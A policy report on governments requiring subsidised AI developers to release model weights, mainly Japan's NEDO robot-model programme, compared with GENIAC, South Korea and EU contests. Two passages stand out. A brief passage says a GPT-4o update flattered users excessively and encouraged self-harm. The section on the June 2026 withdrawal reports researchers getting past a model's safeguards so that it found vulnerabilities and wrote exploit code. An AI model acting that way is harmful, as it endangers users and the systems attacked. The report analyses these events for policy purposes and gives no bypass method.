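# Requiring publicly subsidised AI models to release their weights: safety consequences and alternatives

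## Model weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Some governments that fund the development of AI models impose a release condition, which requires the developer to give others the model's weights, whereas customers normally get only the use of a model. Weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's code, are enough to run and alter it. Japan's 2026 programme currently has such a condition. Under *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the basic plan of NEDO, the state agency that funds the work, trained weights are to be shared widely with Japanese businesses that build or use models. Other schemes have the weights published for everyone.

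The safety consequences depend largely on what a holder of weights can do that a customer of an online service cannot.

### What weights are

A language model is a long calculation that predicts the next piece of text. The code puts the input text, represented as numbers, through a fixed series of operations, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by along the way. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes AI weights as "the set of learned parameters that overlay the model architecture", where the architecture is the plan of the calculation. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time, over a huge body of text, to improve the predictions.

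Training an AI model is expensive, but its weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone who has them has the full result of the training without having paid for it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of the company's two downloadable models took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Its 116.8 billion weights fit in a 60.8 GiB file, small enough for a single 80GB chip. The smaller model, with 20.9 billion weights, runs on machines with as little as 16GB of memory.

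### What a firm needs to run them

To run a model, a firm needs the weights file, the code that carries out the calculation, the tokenizer (the table that cuts text into numbered pieces) and the message format that the developer used in training. OpenAI published the code, tokenizer and format with its models, and said that using the correct format was critical to getting their best performance.

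Running a model also requires hardware, and the amount depends heavily on the model's size. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron runs GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 753 billion weights, on its own premises. Pegatron uses a compressed version that stores each weight in fewer bits (quantisation). This reduces the weights to about 465 GB, which four of Nvidia's B200-class chips can serve; the uncompressed model would need at least eight. The French company Mistral's newest model has 1 trillion weights, and its compressed version also runs on four such chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) put the price of chips for the large open models available at the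 time at over $200,000, and recommended small models for small and mid-sized firms.

Self-hosting does not necessarily save money. Peng and colleagues compared one developer's work over two 28-day periods, first with Anthropic's Claude over the internet and then with GLM in-house. Including labour, the in-house model cost 40.1% less if the developer shared the chips with colleagues, but 43.8% more if the chips were reserved for that one use. In the in-house period, a much higher share of commits also repaired earlier code. A study of one developer is weak evidence for the exact figures, but sharing hardware plausibly affects the cost in many other cases too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,411 developers, in which 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance and updates, and 23% named the complexity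 of deployment and hosting. A release condition therefore most benefits firms that already have chips and engineers, or can rent them.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. It uses the same procedure as the original training, but with far less data. The firm feeds in examples, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's answers closer to the ones the firm wants.

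Mitsubishi Electric's *Domain-Specific Language Models for Manufacturing Industry* (2026) gives a small worked case. The company makes factory automation equipment, and wanted a model that could answer questions about it on the factory floor, for instance when a production line stops. Equipment manuals and incident records are often too confidential to send to an outside service. So Mitsubishi Electric took a publicly available Japanese base model and trained it on company data. The model was tiny by current standards, with 1.8 billion weights, and the work went in three steps:

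1. The engineers continued the model's general training on product manuals, so that it picked up the vocabulary and the facts.
2. They trained it on pairs of questions and answers from the company's FAQs, so that it would reply to a question in a useful form.
3. They trained it to prefer good answers to bad ones. The FAQs held no bad answers, so the engineers took existing answers that were worded much like the right one but were not the same, and used those.

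The tuned model then answered 77.24% of two-choice questions about the company's products correctly. GPT-4o, a general cloud model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 52.03%, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because the company wrote the questions and had trained only that model on its products. A model that misses nearly a quarter of two-choice questions is also too unreliable to be left in charge of a production line. Still, the gain over chance is large for such a small model. In a separate trial, the company ran a model with 3.7 billion weights on an 8GB device, using 2.4GB of memory.

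Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. A method that takes less memory freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) used this method to teach a model of 7 billion weights which sensor best reveals a given fault in equipment such as an electric motor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, used it on a model that writes maintenance reports about worn bearings. The adapter cut the share of reports with unsupported claims to 2%, from 10–12% with detailed instructions alone.

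Adapters do not always suffice. In a study of question answering over industrial technical reports, *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) found that adapter training made no real difference, while full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 28.5% to 42%. The paper attributes this to adapters changing how a model behaves but not what it knows. One model and one dataset are limited evidence for that conclusion, though it fits the bearing case, where the task was to report given facts faithfully.

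A derivative is a model made by altering released weights, for example by fine-tuning, merging two models or compression. Pegatron's quantised GLM is a derivative because quantisation is a form of compression, even though the model had no further training. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions.

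### Safeguards in the weights and around the model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Developers build some safeguards into the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it, and they can train the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI did both with its downloadable models, first filtering out hazardous biosecurity material and later training the models to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters".

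The rest depend on whoever runs the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers handles every request that comes in, and can do a good deal with that position:

- check who is opening an account, and close the account later;
- screen requests and answers with filters, which are usually separate programs;
- keep logs of use and look through them for signs of abuse;
- limit how much any one customer can ask for;
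- repair the model, or withdraw it.

OpenAI has used that last power. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger of OpenAI's downloadable models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which the company could not recall.

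A recipient, meaning a firm or institution that obtains a copy of the weights under a release condition, gets the safeguards in the weights but cannot count on any others. The developer may include filter programs, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch them off. Account checks and logging are done by the host, so they cannot be sent with the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) examines each of the host's powers and finds that all of them are lost for each downloaded copy. The safeguards in the weights can also be lost, sometimes by accident.

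A careful recipient can still build a new outer layer of safeguards. OpenAI tells firms that some of them will need "extra safeguards" to match the protection of its own service. A manufacturer that runs the model for its staff is a host, and can filter and log use as it chooses. But the logs then belong to the manufacturer, and neither the developer nor the government that paid for the model sees them unless a rule requires the manufacturer to share them.

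### Hosted access, domestic release and open release

Hosted access means using a model that stays on the provider's or the state's computers. Customers may use an app or connect their own software through an API, an interface that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune the model through the API by sending data for the host to train it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "hosted access" only for apps and lists the two API arrangements separately. The wider sense is more useful for release conditions because the weights never leave the host in any of the three cases.

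Domestic release means giving the weights only to firms or institutions from the funding country. Open release means publishing them for anyone to download, whatever the licence says. Mistral released Large 4 openly in October 2026 by putting the weights on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models.

Domestic release doesn't fit the usual categories in the literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, with nothing between fine-tuning through an API and public download. Technically, a domestic recipient is in the same position as someone who downloaded an open model, since both hold a complete copy and can do what they like with it. The two kinds of release differ in how many people hold copies and whether anyone has a list of those people.

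### Why "open source" claims more than "open weights"

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the definition requires developers to release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. News reports and companies often use "open source" more loosely, for any model that can be downloaded.

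Few releases meet that definition. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data information it requires. Meta's Llama models, which many people think of as the standard open-source AI, have restrictive licence conditions and don't include training code. Some releases are fuller. For example, a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code for a national model together. Some critics think the definition itself is too lax. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that it permits secret training data, which he regards as the real source code of a neural network.

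The weights matter most for safety. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that access to the weights allows others to repurpose a model, although they cannot reproduce it from scratch without the data and training code. A release that falls far short of open source can therefore still give up nearly all control over the model. A release restricted to domestic recipients cannot be open source, because the open source definition lets anyone who has the system pass it on to anyone else.

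### The five variables of a release condition

"The developer shall release the weights" leaves most of the important questions unanswered. Five variables settle what a release condition amounts to.

- What the developer hands over. The minimum is the weights and the code to run them. A condition can also ask for training code, information about the data, or filter programs, and it can be satisfied with a smaller or compressed version if the wording allows.
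- To whom. The answer may be a short list of named firms, any business or institution in the country, or the whole world.
- When. The developer may have to release during the project, at its end or after a delay. A delay leaves time to find faults while the developer can still mend them for everyone. Mistral previewed Large 4 three weeks before it released the weights, and used customers' feedback in the meantime to train the model further.
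- Under what licence. A licence can permit everything, forbid certain uses, or require that derivatives carry the same terms. Many developers publish an acceptable-use policy as well, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that such policies generally have no legal force unless the licence incorporates them. Even a binding clause may achieve little. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models served Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibits.
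- With what duties attached. Some duties fall on the developer, such as testing the model before release or opening it to auditors. Others can fall on recipients: to guard their copy, keep filters running, keep logs, report incidents. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a standard "safety card" on which developers would disclose a model's ancestry, the origin of its safety training and the results of safety tests. A funder could make such a card compulsory for every derivative.

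## The release conditions governments have set

Japan, South Korea and the European Union have all paid for AI models and sought some openness in return. In its newest programme, Japan promises the weights to Japanese firms. South Korea let bidders propose how open their models would be and favoured more open proposals in the selection. The EU wants models that anyone can download, including those from its newest contest, which limits who can win support.

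The terms also differ in how firmly they bind the developer. If the contract requires the developer to release the weights, withholding them is a breach that the funder can act on. A promise of openness that earns a bidder points is weaker, because it becomes a duty only if the funder writes it into the contract. A stated expectation is weaker still, because a developer can ignore it without breaking any term, although it may struggle to win further funding.

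### Japan's programme for robot models

NEDO drew up its programme, project P26013, in March 2026 to develop a Japanese multimodal foundation model, meaning a large general model that takes in images, video and sound as well as text and that other firms can adapt. The model is intended for robots, factory control and other "physical AI", or AI that runs machines. NEDO wants Japanese manufacturers to have a model they can feed with data from their own factories without depending on foreign developers.

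Japan's government budgeted ¥387.3 billion (about $2.4 billion) for fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (2026) puts the total at up to ¥1 trillion over five years, financed with bonds for the country's green transition. NEDO commissions the work under a research contract instead of subsidising part of a company's own project. It chose a contract because the chips cost more than a private Japanese firm could be expected to pay, and because foreign trade controls could disrupt the market for general models.

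In June 2026 the award went to Noetra, a new company, and AIST, a national research institute. NEDO gave Noetra the development track, which covers building and supplying the models. AIST leads an exploration track, in which it studies theory, components and model designs with research institutions in Japan and abroad.

Noetra has 44 investors, and its core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, according to a joint statement by Noetra and the four companies. The participating companies include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, and Mitsubishi Electric, whose small factory model showed what fine-tuning can do. Many of the firms with the most use for the weights therefore already have a stake in the developer. A release condition matters more to their competitors, who might otherwise have to buy access from a company that their rivals partly own.

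Noetra's first contract runs only to March 2028. Each year, a committee of outside experts holds a "stage gate" review to decide whether the project continues and whether its targets should change. The committee assesses the performance of the models whose weights Noetra is to supply, and technical trends in Japan and abroad. NEDO can cut the budget or stop the work.

### What Japanese firms are to receive, and when

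The basic plan promised weights, and in an April 2026 evaluation plan the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which oversees NEDO, set a target of at least one model with its weights supplied in every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030. METI wants the first model to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use, and later models to handle more kinds of data and reason more deeply.

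The releases are due to start well before the project ends. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reported in June 2026 that Noetra and AIST would release a model as early as that fiscal year and an improved version every year after that, using data from manufacturers and other companies. NEDO's interim target is a model that handles text, images, video and sound by March 2029. It wants firms to work with that model while Noetra develops the final one, which is due by March 2031 and should also handle the physical properties of real spaces.

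METI's yearly count is only a number of models, so Noetra could meet it with a small model each year and keep its largest one for hosted access. The stage gates make that less likely, because the experts judge the performance of the models that Noetra supplies. But neither the count nor the plan commits Noetra to release every model it trains. NEDO also asks only for the weights and does not mention supplying recipients with the training data, training code or filter programs.

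METI also aims for 80% of the state-supported Japanese firms working on physical AI to be using the model by fiscal 2030. A firm counts as a user if it builds a specialised model on top of Noetra's, or if it develops its own system with synthetic data, meaning training examples that Noetra's model has generated. The second kind of use does not require the weights, since a host could generate the examples and send them to the firm. METI could therefore meet part of this target without releasing the weights.

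The documents also differ somewhat on who will get the weights. The basic plan refers to Japanese developers and users. Under the award summary, Noetra will make the weights public "domestically" (国内に公開), in a managed release that takes the competitiveness of Japanese industry into account. In the companies' joint statement, Noetra promised only that its models "will be made available externally and released in stages", depending on research progress and real-world use. The statement did not mention weights or a domestic limit. Hosted access would satisfy that wording but fall short of what NEDO promised.

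Making a file "public domestically" is difficult. If Noetra puts the weights on an ordinary website, people in any country can download them. To keep the release domestic, someone has to check who is requesting the weights, using a rule on who counts as a Japanese business. NEDO has not published such a rule with the programme documents, so it is unclear whether the Japanese subsidiary of an American robot maker would qualify.

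### Who owns the models

Japan's counterpart of the US Bayh-Dole Act normally lets contractors keep the rights to what they invent with public research money. NEDO did not apply that rule to the development track, reasoning that the model would do the most good as social infrastructure for a wide range of businesses in Japan and that no company should commercialise it exclusively.

The special terms of 15 May 2026, which amend NEDO's standard research contract, put this into effect. Under them NEDO acquires three groups of rights from the contractor, free of charge:

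- Patents and other registered rights. The contractor applies for them in its own name and transfers them after registration, or sooner if NEDO sees a special need.
- Copyright in programs, databases and their manuals, and in any work that is meant for licensing to third parties. This passes when NEDO receives the contractor's notice that the work exists.
- Know-how, meaning useful technical information that is not public. This passes when NEDO designates the information after consulting the contractor.

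None of the fourteen articles mentions weights, though a sentence naming them would have removed the doubt about which category they fall under. A model meant for release looks most like a work "meant for licensing to third parties", but that category covers only works protected by copyright, and it is legally uncertain whether numbers produced by training qualify. If they do not, the weights would most likely count as know-how. That category suits a wide release badly, because a contractor that wants a licence to use know-how must satisfy NEDO that it will keep the information strictly secret.

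On the special terms alone, NEDO could also own the copyright in a model without having a copy to hand out, because the contractor can send either a copy of a copyright work or a document with its title, author and date. Other parts of the contract may still require a copy, since the standard terms apply wherever the special ones have no rule.

Noetra, the contractor, has to apply to NEDO for a licence to use the transferred rights, and can ask for a reduced royalty. NEDO grants the licence if the plan would benefit the national economy and people's lives and the applicant has the technical and financial means to carry it out.

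**Exclusive licences.** The contractor can also apply for a "priority" right, which is in fact exclusive, or nominate someone else to hold it. The right normally lasts up to five years from the signing of the licence. NEDO can agree to a longer period if the holder needs it to recover an investment, and can shorten the period if it gives reasons. NEDO takes on no new licensees while the right lasts. For anything that ends up under such a right, it also takes on none during the application period, which for copyright and know-how runs until the contractor submits its results report.

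Giving a single firm an exclusive right over the weights for five years would be hard to reconcile with NEDO's stated reason for taking ownership, because it would prevent the wide domestic release, except to firms that already had a licence. NEDO probably does not intend that. It can refuse an application as long as it states why, and an exclusive right makes more sense for a patented component than for the model itself. But the special terms do not exempt the weights, so only NEDO's discretion prevents such a grant.

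The special terms govern the relationship between NEDO and its contractor. They have no rules on what a recipient may do with the weights, whether it may sublicense them or pass on a copy, who owns a derivative, or whether the recipient must report anything. The research contract could not settle these matters by itself because recipients do not sign it, so a separate licence would have to cover them.

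Because NEDO owns the rights, it is well placed to write the licence. It could decide who qualifies, forbid onward transfer and require recipients to keep logs. A funder that left the rights with the developer would have to negotiate for such terms, so the Japanese state has more potential control over release than an ordinary grant would give it. NEDO has not yet set out the licence terms, which will determine how much of that control it uses.

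On the exploration track, by contrast, the Bayh-Dole counterpart still applies, and the special terms NEDO issued for this track contain no articles on intellectual property. AIST and its partners can therefore keep rights to what they invent. If Noetra builds one of those inventions into a model, a recipient of the model may need permission from a second owner, unless the partners settle this beforehand.

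### Leakage, disclosure and misuse

The people who chose the winner used seven groups of criteria, several of which resemble safety requirements. Bidders had to show that they would prevent technology leaks, including through research partners. They had to identify the main risks to the project, and NEDO gave technology, data and computing resources as examples. They also needed a clear strategy on what to publish and what to protect, "from the standpoint of transparency, public benefit and maintaining competitiveness".

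The criteria do not cover misuse. Bidders did not have to explain how they would test a model for dangerous abilities before handing it over, or what they would do if a recipient used the weights to cause harm. The basic plan, both sets of special terms, METI's evaluation plan and the award summary do not mention misuse either. The plan's performance measures are benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and the handling of several kinds of data.

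The programme addresses security in other ways. The call reminds bidders that Japan's export-control law can cover technology as well as goods. The special terms list 23 kinds of notice or filing that the contractor must report to NEDO if an invention falls under the patent secrecy system, which keeps sensitive patent applications from publication. These reporting rules are detailed, but they don't govern the release of a finished model. Both measures reflect a concern that foreigners might obtain Japanese technology, and a check on nationality would not catch a domestic recipient who misuses it.

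NEDO could add safety requirements during the project. The expert committees can revise the project's targets every year, and the contractor has to consult NEDO and METI on how it presents interim results publicly. NEDO has also specified a survey contract to follow technical trends and help monitor the project, though its stated purpose is to strengthen Japan's competitiveness. A required safety test before each yearly release would fit into this schedule and need few new procedures.

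### GENIAC, where release is optional

Japan's existing scheme for supporting AI developers, GENIAC, has quite different terms. METI and NEDO have run it since February 2024 to help companies pay for computing power. Under NEDO's March 2025 call for proposals, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025), assessors considered how far a bidder would open its model and code and disclose its training data. According to a note in the call, disclosure was not required, so a bidder could withhold its weights, accept a lower mark on that point and still win.

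The next call, NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (January 2026), moved further away from weight release. Winners keep their intellectual property but must share the know-how they gain, as far as they can make it public, for example in technical blog posts or talks. This does not necessarily mean publishing models, source code or datasets. Assessors now score how much know-how a bidder plans to share, and opening the model is no longer a criterion.

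Winners must also protect their core technologies, which can include unpublished software, from disclosure. They must identify these technologies, limit the number of employees with access, and bind business partners to secrecy. A winner that fails to correct shortcomings can lose its grant.

The difference between GENIAC and P26013 follows from what the state is paying for. GENIAC covers half of a large company's eligible costs and two-thirds of a smaller one's, for a project that normally lasts six months. The company pays the rest and expects to sell the result. In P26013 the state commissions a shared model for other firms to build on, which gives it a much stronger claim to the weights. P26013 does not represent Japan's general policy on subsidised models.

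Some Japanese weights are public without any such condition. The National Institute of Informatics released *LLM-jp-4*, a family of language models, under an open-source licence, as it announced in *Release of New Japanese LLMs*. The institute works with LLM-jp, a research community that normally works in the open. On its download page, *Release*, the community asks users to follow the government's AI guideline of December 2025 and to take responsibility for their own use of the models. The request applies to users anywhere in the world, and the community has no practical way to check whether they comply.

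### South Korea's scored openness

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a contest to develop a national foundation model. Five teams entered in August 2025, each led by a Korean company, and the ministry eliminates teams in rounds. It dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in the first round in January 2026, after a dispute over foreign components in some of the models.

Bidders proposed their own policies on openness, and the ministry rewarded these in the selection instead of imposing one release rule on all of them. Each policy is a scored promise, as defined above, and its legal force depends on the agreement the team then signed. The teams also chose their own licences, so what a user may do with the weights varies by model.

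It is therefore misleading to call the Korean project a mandate or a version of the Japanese programme. The weights that teams have published are available to foreigners too. Korea restricts the contest to domestic teams to build up a domestic industry, while Japan also wants to direct the finished weights to domestic users. Competition may still produce a good deal of openness while teams believe that openness will help them survive the next round, but that incentive disappears after the last round.

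### The EU's two contests

The EU's Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024 awarded four young companies computing time on public supercomputers. In exchange, each had to either release its model under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings. A winner could therefore meet the terms by publishing a paper, without releasing its weights.

Even the first option was narrow, because a licence that forbids commercial use does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Such a release would have been of little use to a manufacturer that wanted to build the model into a product. The licence makes much less difference to safety, because a person who intends to misuse the weights can still download them.

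The Frontier AI Grand Challenge of 2026 has stricter rules on both release and eligibility. It calls for open models and no longer accepts published findings instead. It is open only to applicants under EU control, so a European subsidiary of a foreign company would not qualify. The prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers.

The EU restricts who may receive the subsidy but lets anyone have the weights, which is almost the opposite of the Japanese programme. Japan also requires a bidder to be a Japanese company or university with a research base in the country, but it is more flexible about partners and lets foreign institutions join if the project needs their abilities or facilities. A foreign university could therefore help develop the Japanese model and still be outside the group that is to receive the weights. GENIAC's rules are looser still,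 and its 2025 call expressly admitted the Japanese subsidiaries of foreign companies.

Rules on applicants don't limit who can obtain a model after release. When an EU-controlled developer publishes its weights, users in Shenzhen and California can download them on the same day as users in Lyon. A control test addresses the worry that foreign owners might influence the developer, but a government worried about who will hold the weights needs a rule on recipients. Among these schemes, only P26013 aims for one.

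| Scheme | What the developer hands over, and when | Who may receive it | Licence and duties on recipients | What holds the developer to it | Who may be funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, P26013 (2026) | Trained weights of at least one model a year, fiscal 2026–2030 | Japanese businesses that develop or use models | Not yet set out; NEDO is to own the rights | Programme target and the winner's plan, backed by yearly reviews | Japanese firms and universities, with foreign partners where needed |
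| Japan, GENIAC (2025 call) | Whatever the bidder offers to open | Depends on the offer | Developer's choice | Scored, expressly not required | Japanese firms and universities, including subsidiaries of foreign firms |
| Japan, GENIAC (2026 call) | Know-how, as far as it can be public; weights optional | The public, for the know-how | Developer's choice if it releases a model | Duty to share know-how; no duty to release weights | Japanese firms and universities, with foreign partners where needed |
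| South Korea, national model contest (from 2025) | Models, as each team proposed | Anyone, where a team publishes | Each team's own licence | Scored promise; legal force depends on each agreement | Korean-led teams |
| EU, Large AI Grand Challenge (2024) | The model, or published findings instead | Anyone | Open licence limited to non-commercial use | Condition of the prize, with a choice of how to meet it | Young European companies |
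| EU, Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026) | An open model | Anyone | Open licence | Condition of the prize | Applicants under EU control |

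## The case for requiring release

The case for making a subsidised developer hand over its weights has five premises:

1. What the public pays for should benefit more than the firm that was paid.
2. Copying weights costs very little, so keeping other firms out wastes value.
3. Hosted access does not meet the needs of domestic firms.
4. Firms will use the weights if they get them.
5. No weaker condition would achieve the same.

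Public funding and the fact that weights can be copied cheaply are reasons to give many firms some form of access, but a low-priced online service could also provide that. To justify requiring release of the weights themselves, a government has to show that domestic firms need them, would use them and could not manage with more limited access.

### Public money

The principle that the public should share in what it pays for fits Japan's programme well. NEDO commissions the whole model, and most of the benefits the government hopes for would arise outside Noetra. METI wants Japanese companies to hold over 30% of the world market for AI robots in 2040, worth about ¥20 trillion. It also expects AI to help cut about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035. A single developer cannot achieve either goal, because many robot makers and factories have to adopt the technology first.

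But a government can get a return without requiring developers to release the weights. A successful developer pays taxes and sells useful products, and the state could also take shares, charge a royalty or negotiate cheap access for everyone. The public is entitled to some benefit from a model it pays for, and to more benefit the more it pays. The claim to the weights is therefore stronger in Japan's new programme than under GENIAC, where companies pay part of the cost themselves.

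### Cheap copies and an expensive original

Model weights are a non-rival good, meaning that one firm's use of them doesn't prevent another from using them. Any price above the cost of copying therefore shuts out some firms that would have benefited from the model.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) compared prices on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights, cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (a token is roughly a word), while open ones cost 23 cents, as Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* Open models cost less because any company can host them, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In a domestic release, only Japanese companies could host the model, so the price might fall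 less.

Nagle and Yue calculated that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better. That total is much less certain than the price gap between the models, because they extrapolated it from about 1% of the market. They also left out the cost of switching and the value of fine-tuning, so the true benefit could be larger or smaller.

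The main objection is that the first copy of a model is very expensive to make, and a developer who has to share it may invest less in making it. Open models earn little relative to their use. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that they processed 56% of the tokens that passed through the AI gateway of Vercel, a cloud company, in August 2026 but took only 14% of the estimated spending. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs. Release could also hurt other developers. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that open models limit what closed labs can charge even without winning market share. A free model from Noetra could similarly undercut Japanese developers that paid for part of their own training.

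The objection is weaker when the state pays for the original, because the developer then has less money to recover. Developers can also gain from sharing. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* finds that they learn from the firms that build on their models, which improves the next generation and wins more users later. Noetra attracted investors despite planning to make its models available to outsiders. This is weak evidence, since many of the investors are likely users who could benefit even if Noetra never made a profit.

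A contractor that earns nothing extra from a better model may still put in less effort, for example by keeping its best engineers for other work. METI plans to track how much private money the contractor invests alongside the project, which would help show whether this happens, but as of April 2026 it had not set a target.

### What hosted access does not provide

NEDO wants a Japanese model partly to protect factory data and partly because foreign governments can apply their trade controls outside their own territory. It is also concerned about electricity use, because Japan produces little of its own energy and Japanese companies currently build specialised models from foreign ones. If Japan relies on foreign models, the efficiency of its AI may depend on the developers' business plans and their home countries' energy situation.

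These are reasons to have a domestic model, and Noetra could address most of them by running one on its own computers. The reasons for giving each firm a copy are more specific.

**Confidential data.** A firm that runs a model on its own servers does not have to send its data to anyone. A host can promise to delete the data it receives, but it sometimes needs to keep that data for safety reasons. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A manufacturer with unreleased designs might refuse such terms.

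**Offline machines.** A robot that depends on a remote model stops working properly when the connection fails. Some factories also keep their machines off the internet.

One argument for requiring release is price. The dating company Tinder estimated in January 2026 that it would spend about $1 million on AI that year, but by July the annual figure had reached $10 million, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). Tinder has started moving some requests to open models. However, a state could also limit prices by capping what a subsidised host charges. Self-hosting saves money only if a firm keeps its chips in use.

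A host can withdraw a model at any time, by choice or under orders, cutting off its users. This happened to customers around the world in June 2026.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

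Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

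The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the tests on weaker models and found that they could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese open-weight lab. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

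Access remains conditional. The US commerce secretary warned in a letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, Noqta reported. Under government pressure, OpenAI also restricted access to its GPT-5.6 models, at first offering them only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

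Foreign governments were alarmed. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) described the order as the first time Washington had effectively used its "kill switch" on foreign users of American AI. Japan had its own reason to worry because its government and some of its banks had just gained access to an earlier Mythos model for cyber defence (Asia News Network, *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence*, 2026). The order did not cover that model, but a similar order could have.

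The withdrawal is good evidence that relying on a foreign host is risky, but weaker evidence for a release condition, because a model that Noetra hosted in Japan would also have stayed online. A firm with its own copy avoids a few more risks, such as the host going bankrupt, raising its prices or dropping an old version. The firm would still depend on foreign chips, as would Noetra, which plans a computing centre with about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

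A government that protects firms in this way also gives up the ability to cut off access to a dangerous model quickly. The US could stop access within hours because Anthropic held the only copies the government had to worry about. Japan could not do the same if hundreds of firms already had a dangerous model's weights.

### Whether firms use open weights, and what they save

Firms increasingly use open-weight models. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports that their share of companies' token traffic rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November in an index by the software company Databricks. On Vercel's gateway, their share rose from 11% in April to 36% in July, according to the company's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and reached a majority in August. Nagle and Yue's finding that closed models handled 80%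 of tokens in 2025 is therefore out of date. However, Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so they probably move faster than most firms.

Cost seems to be the main reason companies use open models. The telecoms company AT&T, which processes about 45 billion tokens a day, runs around 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July, entirely because customers chose cheaper models, and another 23.2% in August.

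Much of this growth, however, is in hosted access to models with public weights. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they start running them themselves. It points to specialist hosts such as Fireworks, which says that over 95% of its traffic comes from models adapted to customers' own data. Fireworks could not adapt or serve these models without the weights. Most of the benefit of release may therefore reach firms that never hold a copy. A domestic release would work the same way only if Japanese cloud companies counted as recipients and were allowed to serve other firms.

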